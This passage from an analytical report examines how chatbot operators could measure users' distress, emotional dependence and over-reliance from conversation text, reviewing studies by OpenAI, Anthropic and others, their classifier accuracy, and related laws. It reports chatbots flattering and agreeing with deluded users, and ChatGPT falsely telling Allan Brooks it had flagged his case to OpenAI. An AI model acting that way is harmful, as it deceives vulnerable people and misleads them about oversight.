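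The AI's expressions of certainty may be more useful to an operator. Welzel and Vincent cite work by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. An operator can count such phrases in the AI's replies without inferring anything about the user's mind.

### Distress and emotional dependence

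None of the experiments described so far tested whether distressed people accept more wrong advice. The largest studies of emotion in chatbot use concern emotional dependence instead. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two connected papers. One covers ChatGPT's ordinary users and a randomised trial, and the other covers only the trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers that both papers used.

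The team used 25 classifiers, each consisting of a question for an LLM to answer about a conversation. Five broad ones checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and potential dependence. If a relevant broad classifier gave a positive result, the program applied some of the 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user was seeking support or became distressed when the chatbot was unavailable. The team checked each classifier only on a small set of internal examples, and presents the classifiers' results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgements of individual conversations.

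#### ChatGPT's ordinary users

The team ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. The classifiers processed transcripts of spoken conversations, so the results may not apply to typed prompts. Among roughly 6,000 English-speaking power users, most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

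The team also received 4,076 survey responses, but could compare answers with classifier results for only about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as the narrower ones for affection and seeking support. This is evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves. However, people can consider a chatbot a friend without needing it, and the paper charts the comparison without reporting a correlation or an AUC. Respondents also chose to answer a pop-up survey, so they may have been unusually attached to ChatGPT or unusually willing to talk about it.

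#### The 28-day trial

The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. It randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They had to use it for at least five minutes a day, and they completed questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

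Phang and colleagues compared the classifier results with participants' early questionnaire scores. Participants who were lonelier or spent less time with other people showed more emotional cues in their conversations. The team saw no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use. The text cues therefore tracked loneliness better than the dependence a monitor would be looking for. Dependence may have been hard to detect because participants reported so little of it, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

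Participants who used ChatGPT most showed more emotional cues and also became more dependent, so cues and dependence can be correlated even if the cues add no information beyond the amount of use. The best predictor of emotional engagement was total time spent, which a company can measure without reading any messages.

Long conversations also trigger more false alarms. In the trial, one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation. If a classifier misfires on 1 per cent of messages, it will wrongly mark about 10 per cent of conversations with 10 messages and 63 per cent of those with 100. Phang and colleagues tested a correction:

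adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number that triggered the classifier, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The score is the chance that K randomly chosen messages include at least one that triggered the classifier. If one of 20 messages triggered it and K is 10, the conversation scores 0.5 instead of 1. The correction reduced the difference between the heaviest users and the others, but the pattern remained.

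*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results. The table gives regression coefficients for emotional dependence at the end of the trial, controlling for its earlier level. A positive coefficient means more dependence.

| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 0.13 |
| Longer daily use | 0.10 |
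| Seeing the AI as a friend | 0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | −0.06 |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.11 |

Participants rated their trust at the end of the trial, when they also reported their dependence, so dependence could have caused the trust. Earlier dependence was by far the best predictor of later dependence, with a coefficient of 0.76.

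The result for personal topics is a problem for any monitor that treats emotional language as a sign of dependence. People assigned to personal topics triggered the classifiers more often than the other groups, so a monitor would have ranked them at greatest risk, yet they ended up slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The monitor would have done better with the text group, which used more emotional cues and became more dependent than the voice groups. The difference for personal topics disappeared among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, so emotional conversation does not reliably protect people either.

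The trial surveyed participants about their feelings and habits but did not test whether they accepted wrong answers. It provides evidence about emotional dependence, but not about whether distress leads to over-reliance on factual advice.

### Copying, scrolling and editing

Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance more directly. Their 77 participants, mostly young people from two universities, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot whose answers included planted errors, which it defended when challenged. Participants had up to 15 minutes per task.

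- **Quiz.** Participants ranked items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The chatbot recommended a wrong order. Over-reliance was how much worse they did with its help.
- **Summary.** They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 errors, such as replacing "particulates" with "cells". Over-reliance was the share of the errors that remained in the summary.
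- **Trip.** They planned a visit to Copenhagen and could search the web. The chatbot had 20 errors to offer, including wrong admission prices, and the team counted how many ended up in the plan.

The last two measures depend partly on how much a participant wrote. Someone who asked the chatbot about only three sights could not have seen most of the 20 errors, so they would score low even if they accepted every error they saw.

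A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses. The team split these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and turned each action into 37 numbers. A neural network compressed each window, and a clustering program grouped similar windows. The team then examined the groups with unusually high or low over-reliance and found five patterns.

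| Pattern | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance | Task | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times, sometimes with edits afterwards | Trip | 32 |
| Reading the task first | – | Scrolled through the task page at the start | Summary, trip | 22, 13 |
| Returning to the chatbot | Looked back for each item | Read the answer, then ranked several items alone | Quiz | 25 |
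| Finding a place to edit | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small changes at particular points | Summary | 34 |
| Hesitating | Paused, wrote and rewrote a question, then accepted the answer | – | Quiz | 9 |

All five patterns come from mouse and keyboard activity. The clustering program's input included how many keys each person pressed but not what they typed. The team read the messages only afterwards, to help interpret the hesitation pattern, and found questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" That user had noticed something wrong, and a certainty score might have detected the doubt.

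The study doesn't show how well the patterns would identify over-reliance in new people. The team used the test data to decide which groups to keep, so that data can't provide an independent check on the patterns. The team kept a group only if its average over-reliance was similar in the training and test data, which left 54 of the original 154. Of those 54, only 18 had significantly high or low over-reliance.

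Some of those 18 may be due to chance. Even if none of the 154 groups were connected with over-reliance, we would expect about eight to look significantly high or low in the training data at the usual 5 per cent level. The number could be higher because successive windows began only one second apart and shared most of their actions, so they were far from independent. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

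The team also has no direct evidence of what participants were thinking. In pilot tests, people asked to think aloud either stopped talking or found that it added to their cognitive load. The team therefore interpreted the patterns using psychological theories and participants' later descriptions of their strategies. The time limit or low motivation could also have caused much of the copying.

Still, the patterns are more closely connected to over-reliance than mood or load is, because pasting an answer without editing it is part of how the error gets into the final work. A chatbot company would have trouble tracking them, mainly because it can record copying on its own page but usually can't see what happens in the user's document. The team also collected the participants' conversations with the chatbot, so it could directly test the inference from text to over-reliance by scoring those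 messages for load, certainty and distress and comparing the scores with the errors each person kept.

### Overlap between the AI's text and the user's

If an operator has the user's finished text, it can measure how much of the AI's answer is in it. Welzel and Vincent tested this with 47 people who read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Their simplest measure was Jaccard similarity:

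similarity = different words in both texts ÷ different words in either text

The overlap averaged 0.108 when people had seen the AI's suggestion and 0.093 when they hadn't. Even those who hadn't seen it used many of the same words, because they were writing about the same story. Without this comparison, a researcher might have attributed all of the overlap to the AI.

The difference in overlap was larger in the analytical task, where the AI gave a complete answer (0.128 compared with 0.104), than in the creative task, where it gave only an outline (0.087 compared with 0.082, a small and non-significant difference). If scores in the analytical task follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the AI's answer would have a higher overlap than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 74 per cent of the time. Similarity in sentiment increased in both tasks.

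These differences show that people adopted some of the AI's wording and tone, but not that they over-relied on it, because the suggestions contained no errors. Welzel and Vincent make the same distinction. Participants' workload ratings also didn't track adoption. In the analytical task, where adoption increased most, no workload rating changed significantly. In the creative task, people who saw the outline reported significantly more effort, although their wording was hardly closer to the AI's. The team made many comparisons, so the effort result could be due to chance.

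When a chatbot makes an error, similarity can even be higher for a user who corrects it than for one who adopts it. Suppose the chatbot writes "keep records for three years" and the correct period is six. A treasurer who corrects this to "keep the records for six years" shares four of the seven distinct words in the two sentences, a similarity of 0.57. One who adopts the error and writes "three years is the legal minimum" shares only two of nine, or 0.22. To detect over-reliance, a program would have to check whether the user's text kept the wrong claim, as Liu and colleagues did with their planted errors.

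### Multiplying the correlations

None of these studies compares load, certainty or distress scores from users' own words with how often the same users accepted wrong advice. Until a study does, an operator can estimate how strong the connection might be from how well the scores measure mental state and how closely mental state is related to over-reliance.

Let M be the user's mental state, S the text score and R over-reliance, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

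S = aM + e

R = bM + u

where a is the correlation between score and state, b is the correlation between state and over-reliance, and e and u stand for everything else that affects S and R. If e and u are unrelated to M, the correlation between the score and over-reliance is

ab + average of (e × u)

If text is related to over-reliance only through the user's mental state, the second term is zero and the correlation is ab. The table uses an assumed value of 0.30 for b.

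| Text score | a | a × b | Share of variance in over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed words and momentary emotion, best result in the Dutch study | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Spoken words and momentary emotion, best result in the same study | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.6% |
| Depression estimates from a week with the chatbot Ash | 0.67 | 0.20 | 4% |
| A perfect measure of the state | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.075, someone in the upper half of the text scores has about a 52 per cent chance of being in the upper half for over-reliance. A perfect measure of the mental state would raise that chance only to 60 per cent.

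These estimates are probably too high for most chatbots, since Ash's users had come to talk about their mental health. The value of 0.30 for b is an assumption, and the experiments on load suggest it may also be too high. The difference in use between the easy and hard tasks in *Guided By AI* corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, and use is not the same as over-reliance. With b at 0.12, even a score as good as the Ash estimates would correlate with over-reliance at only 0.08. If different users respond to load in opposite ways, b could be close to zero.

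### Text that shows reliance directly

The second term in the formula need not be zero, because people sometimes write about what they are doing with an answer. A user who types "I'll just send what you wrote" intends to rely on the answer, whatever their load, certainty or distress. Such messages could make a text score considerably more accurate than the table suggests. If a × b is 0.20 and direct evidence of reliance adds another 0.20, the correlation would be 0.40, higher than a perfect measure of the mental state could achieve alone.

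The extra term can also be negative. If careful users write long messages while they check an answer, a load score based on length will be higher for people who over-rely less, and this could cancel out any correlation that comes from load itself.

Operators can use direct evidence of how users rely on answers without first inferring a mental state. An LLM could label whether users say they will use an answer unchanged, ask for a source, report checking the answer or correct it. Human readers can verify these labels more easily than a claim about working memory because the labels describe what a message says. They would still miss the many users who copy an answer and leave without writing anything.

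Direct labels would also measure reliance, and only some reliance is over-reliance. "I'll just send what you wrote" is a sensible response to a good draft of an email. To tell the two apart, a company could start with errors it can identify afterwards, such as citations of court cases that don't exist. It could ask users who received one whether they used it, then compare their answers with both the direct labels and the mental-state scores.

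## What AI companies and regulators already measure in conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI both use language models to label their users' conversations for signs of distress and emotional dependence. Their published figures show what a company can learn from text on a very large scale, but none is an over-reliance rate, because nobody counted how many wrong answers users received and accepted.

### Anthropic's pipeline

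Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" people by leading them to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

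1. **Screening.** A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discards conversations that have little to do with the question, such as pure coding help. It kept 110,233 (7.35 per cent).
2. **Rating.** A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, follows written rubrics to rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.
3. **Looking for harm.** If the risk is moderate or severe, the larger model also checks for signs that the user acted on a false belief or regretted following the AI.
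4. **Summarising.** The model describes the behaviour in each conversation, a program groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Researchers can then study the patterns without reading anyone's messages.

Three of the scales measure the risk of disempowerment. The other four, which the team calls amplifying factors, describe the user. The table gives their approximate rates, mostly from Anthropic's summary of the study.

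| Factor | Meaning of "severe" | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | In acute crisis or imminent danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | Sense of identity bound up with the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | Cannot function without the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | Treats the AI as a master, parent or god | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

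The most common severe risk was reality distortion, in which the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information. It occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind, and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

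The screening may have lowered these rates slightly. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 12 per cent of those the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

### What the rubrics count

The scale for reliance and dependency measures emotional dependence. Its key question is "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" Under the rubric, the model should rely on what users explicitly say and do, "not on inferences about their mental state". A statement such as "I can't function without you" counts as evidence of dependence. The model should not treat writing style, long messages, long conversations or heavy use as signs of a problem. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)*, by contrast, infers a user's cognitive load partly from message length.

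This caution makes the ratings easier to check, but it also limits the model to detecting dependence only in people who describe it. Someone who consults Claude before every decision but never says so would probably get a low rating.

Some of the rubric's examples are poorly chosen. The four examples of "none" for reliance include a person who manages their diabetes well and an introvert who enjoys being alone. These examples show that the people are stable, but not how they would cope without the AI. A model that learns from such examples might confuse reliance with vulnerability, which has its own scale.

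The meaning of "Are you sure?" depends on context. The rubrics for reality distortion and authority projection list it as an example of pushback, which suggests that the user is thinking critically. But in a group of conversations rated moderate for reliance, users asked it repeatedly despite consistent answers, as part of compulsive reassurance-seeking.

The study's search for harm is its closest measure of over-reliance. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the model detected signs that users had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that they had taken an action at odds with their values. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

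### How well the ratings match a human reader's

To test the rubrics, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 260 of them (74 per cent) and was within one level for 337 (96 per cent). The paper's main text reports only the second result, as "over 95%".

It is easy to be within one level of the correct rating when most people show no sign of a problem. A program that always answered "none" would be within one level whenever the correct rating was "none" or "mild". If Claude's ratings of the 1.5 million conversations were all correct, such a program would get these results on the same conversations.

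| Factor | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| Attachment | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Reliance and dependency | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Authority projection | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The program would never find a dependent user, but on every factor it would be within one level more often than Claude was in the test.

The comparison is unfair to Claude, because the team deliberately included many conversations that an earlier version of the classifiers had rated severe. "None" would be a worse guess for these conversations, but the appendix does not give the number of human labels at each level, which we would need to work out how much worse. If the four levels were equally common, a program that always answered "none" would be exactly right 25 per cent of the time and within one level 50 per cent of the time. But a conversation chosen for severe attachment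 may well be "none" on other scales. If every conversation were severe on one scale and "none" on the other six, the program would be exactly right for 6/7 of the labels, or 86 per cent. Claude was within one level 96 per cent of the time, which is better than the program in either case, but it matched the label exactly only 74 per cent of the time, which would be worse than the program in the second case. A table showing how often each human label received each of Claude's ratings would show whether Claude does better than the program.

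The study often combines "moderate" and "severe" cases into a single rate, so rating a mild case as moderate raises that rate, even though the test counts the rating as within one level.

The results for authority projection suggest that larger errors also occur. This scale is for users who place the AI above themselves, and users who place themselves above it should be rated "none". But when the team sorted 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, the second most common type was users who made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Each of those ratings was at least two levels too high. The model may have based them on the words "master" and "servant" without identifying who served whom, much as a dictionary-based measure would.

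Because only one person labelled the transcripts, the test also cannot show how often two people would agree. More importantly, the labeller knew nothing about the users beyond the same transcripts. To find out whether people rated as dependent have trouble coping without an AI, the researchers would have to ask them or observe them when it is unavailable.

### One model rates both the factor and the harm

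Conversations rated higher on the amplifying factors were more likely to carry a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Among conversations with that level of risk, signs of actual harm also became more common as the ratings rose, especially for authority projection and attachment. Sharma and colleagues take this as support for using the factors as indicators of risk.

An operator might be able to use signs of dependence to find people who are likely to come to harm. But part of the association between dependence and harm follows from how the ratings are defined. One example of severe reliance is a user who can't make any decision without asking the AI, and severe action distortion means that the user "outsources many decisions and actions". The same messages could justify both ratings, even if the rater made no mistakes.

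The same model also rated both sides from the same text, so a single misunderstanding can affect both ratings. When harm is rare, a few such errors can make unrelated things look strongly associated. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users are dependent and 1,000 come to harm, but the two are unrelated, so only 10 people are in both groups. If the model also misreads 200 role-play conversations as real and marks the user in each as both dependent and harmed, dependence and harm can appear strongly associated.

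| | Conversations | Marked as harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as dependent | 1,200 | 210 | 17.5% |
| Not marked as dependent | 98,800 | 990 | 1.0% |

Errors in 0.2 per cent of conversations make dependent users seem over 17 times as likely to come to harm. The rubric for reality distortion excludes role-play, but one group rated moderate for vulnerability consisted of role-play about trauma. The team often could not tell whether the themes in it had personal significance for the user.

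Conversation length could also contribute, because longer conversations are more likely to contain both a statement of dependence and a sign of harm. The summaries of severe cases often mention conversations with 200 or more exchanges.

Anthropic could reduce these problems by having one model rate dependence from the first half of a conversation and another look for harm in the second half, then comparing conversations of similar length and topic. It would do better still to ask users a month later whether they regretted anything they had done on the AI's advice, because the outcome would no longer come from the transcript.

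### Approval ratings and trends

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues rated the risk of disempowerment in more than 500,000 conversations that had received this feedback. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of risk.

Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, partly because the program often identified these cases from expressions of regret. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. These users did not know anything was wrong, so a monitor that relies on signs of distress or doubt is likely to miss them while they are still pleased with the AI.

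The feedback applies to whole conversations, and people who give it may not be typical users. The study also can't show whether the same people would have preferred a less risky answer. The team therefore tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Preference models score possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. On 360 artificial prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement, choosing the answers the preference model scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

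The share of feedback conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. User vulnerability also rose substantially. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the team could not determine the cause. People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or different people may have started giving feedback. Personal conversations may also make up a larger share of the feedback because models make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about. In each case, the rate could rise even if no individual user became more vulnerable.

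### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had a reported 800 million weekly users that October, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI distinguishes "healthy engagement" from patterns such as an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

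The figures look similar to Anthropic's, but they count different things.

| Company and measure | Counted in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, heightened emotional attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, heightened emotional attachment | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, severe attachment | Conversations | 0.08% |
| Anthropic, severe reliance and dependency | Conversations | 0.04% |

OpenAI's rate is five times as high for users as for messages. A person who sends one worrying message and 99 ordinary ones can count as an affected user, even though only 1 per cent of their messages are worrying. A comparison of OpenAI's rate for users with Anthropic's rate for conversations would reflect this difference in counting as well as differences in the companies' definitions, models and customers.

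Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified these exchanges and for not committing to regular updates. OpenAI warns that changes in its tools may make future figures hard to compare with these, and acknowledges that small differences in method can greatly change estimates of such rare events.

OpenAI had clinicians judge whether some of ChatGPT's answers were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Because they were rating answers, their agreement isn't evidence of how well anyone can recognise an emotionally dependent user. How good the agreement is also depends on how many answers they approved. Two clinicians who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each approved 80 per cent at random, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, which is not far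 below the actual rate.

Most of OpenAI's other published results also concern the chatbot's behaviour. An automated grader found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5, tested on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, followed OpenAI's guidelines 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed 507 answers to such conversations found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models, and an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the safety report published with a model) already lists the emotional reliance scores.

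These tests can show whether a chatbot encourages someone who says they prefer it to real people, but finding out whether its users become less dependent would require following them over time. OpenAI's later work on risks that become clear only over many messages covered self-harm and harm to others, but not growing dependence, which also develops gradually.

### Chat logs from delusional episodes

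Delusional episodes are a more extreme form of over-reliance, because the user repeatedly accepts a chatbot's false claims and comes to harm. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks had no history of mental illness and stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

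Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained Brooks's transcript of more than a million words and ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had published as part of its research with the MIT Media Lab. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent for affirming that he was unique.

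These classifiers rated the chatbot's messages, so OpenAI could have noticed the problem without estimating Brooks's mental state. The results are strong evidence that ChatGPT was extremely flattering in this case. But to use the classifiers as an alarm, an operator would also need to know how often they flag ordinary conversations. If they found unwavering agreement in 60 per cent of messages to people who came to no harm, the 85 per cent in Brooks's case would be much less remarkable.

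Detecting a problem also does little good if nobody acts on it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks asked ChatGPT to report to OpenAI what had happened. ChatGPT replied that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually added another. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not flag a conversation or see whether the company's systems had flagged one. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team that the experience had had "a severe psychological impact" on him. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

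*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to have feelings". Gemini 3 Flash then scored, from 0 to 10, how well each message fitted each code. A score of at least 7 usually counted as a match, but codes about harm required a 9.

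Of the users' messages, 15.5 per cent were coded as delusional. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were flattering or excessively agreeable. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to express romantic interest.

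Moore and colleagues checked the codes on 560 messages. For each code, they took ten that Gemini had marked as matches and ten at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9 per cent of the messages, with a kappa of 0.566. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 49 per cent agreement, and that Gemini achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, with a related version of kappa at 0.613. A program that always answered "no" could reach very high raw agreement when matches are rare, but its kappa would be 0.

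For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged.

| Code | Flagged by Gemini | Confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| User has suicidal thoughts | 81 | 69 (85%) |
| User has violent thoughts | 133 | 82 (62%) |

This removed the false alarms but could not find messages that Gemini had missed. Moore and colleagues point out that people may use euphemisms for suicide, and that the model had trouble telling role-play from sincere statements even after several revisions of its instructions. Gemini also had only the three preceding messages as context for each message it scored, so it could easily miss the significance of a remark that depended on something said a week earlier.

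The study provides much better evidence of harm than most research on chat logs, because journalists had investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events. It is less useful for testing a warning system, because the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which leaves no group of unharmed users in which to count false alarms. Moore and colleagues say that their codes are meant to describe these conversations, not to detect delusional ones in general. They also recommend caution about estimates of how common a problem is that rely on a language model's labels, and call for manual review and open methods.

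### What the law requires

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*), but the section does not define "evidence-based". An operator might argue that agreement with human readers is enough. Comparison with clinical interviews would be much better evidence, because it would test whether the people flagged are actually suicidal.

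From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law limits the report to this information, so it won't include the detector's error rates, which makes the number of referrals hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users, and one detects 900 while the other detects 450. The first will report twice as many referrals, and the public could mistake the safer service for the more dangerous one. The law requires operators to measure only suicidal thoughts, not emotional dependence or over-reliance.

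In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers would have needed a way to measure dependence, but researchers have not agreed on a standard one.

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which covers their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited uses of AI, this definition excludes inferring emotions from written text but includes inferring them from how a person types. A program that estimates distress only from a user's words would fall outside the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces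 and schools, though data protection law would still apply. Adding typing speed or how long each key is pressed could bring the program under the ban. In the Dutch study of phone users, these typing measures barely predicted emotions, so an employer who added them would take on a serious legal risk for very little extra accuracy.

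## Using such a signal as an alignment metric

A company with a score for its users' mental state could use it to change how the chatbot treats one user, to track the average across all users from month to month, or to choose between models and train new ones. Each use needs its own evidence. Changing how the chatbot treats one user requires a score that is accurate for that person. Tracking the average requires error rates that stay the same over time, and comparing models requires error rates that are the same for both. Training requires a score that stays accurate while a model is learning to change it.

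### Intervening with one user

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of conversations involve a user whose state warrants help. Suppose also that a monitor flags 90 per cent of these conversations (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99 per cent of the others (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 that involve such a user. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, or 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8 per cent.

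The same monitor does much better where the problem is common.

| Conversations that warrant help | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

OpenAI compares its own monitoring to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms because a system that flagged fewer conversations would miss too many unsafe ones.

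For half of the alarms to be true at a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.91 per cent. Adding a second check on the flagged conversations is probably easier. If it confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones, it reduces 90 true and 1,000 false alarms to 81 and 100, so about 45 per cent of the remaining alarms are true. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two language models may both mistake the same role-play for a real crisis.

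Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alarm. With 999 false alarms for every 90 true ones, an intervention is worthwhile only if it does at least 11 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one. Showing a helpline number could easily meet that standard, while locking someone's account probably would not. OpenAI's "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from earlier messages into ChatGPT's later replies, are a mild intervention. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them.

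Stronger interventions can harm the people they are meant to help. Morrin (2026) warns in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* against assuming that a chatbot can safely end a conversation as soon as suicide comes up. In psychotherapy, early or imposed endings are associated with worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve while someone stays in contact with them. This evidence comes from human helpers, so it is a reason to test whether abrupt chatbot refusals do harm but doesn't prove that they do.

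Morrin, a clinical researcher at King's College London, also argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. An agitated person and a calm one may write similar things, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. If so, better models will not remove all the errors, because some of the necessary information is not in the text.

### Following a trend across all users

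A company that only wants to know whether distress is rising can tolerate many wrong labels, provided it knows how often they occur. The share of conversations that a monitor flags is

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. In the example above, the monitor flags 1.089 per cent of conversations. The correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, which is the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

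The correction can be large even for common problems. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a similar adjustment to 2,977 incident logs from British police. The language model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4 per cent of the logs, and the adjustment lowered this to 22.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 19.4 to 26.7.

For rare problems, the corrected figure depends almost entirely on the specificity. Suppose it falls unnoticed from 99 to 98.9 per cent. The monitor flags 1.189 per cent of conversations, and the company, still using 99 per cent in the formula, gets (0.01189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89 = 0.21 per cent. Distress seems to have doubled, although users are no more distressed than before. If the specificity had instead risen to 99.1 per cent, the estimate would have been slightly below zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used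 a language model to find rare events in police crash reports, warns that near a prevalence of one in a thousand the corrected count becomes meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect.

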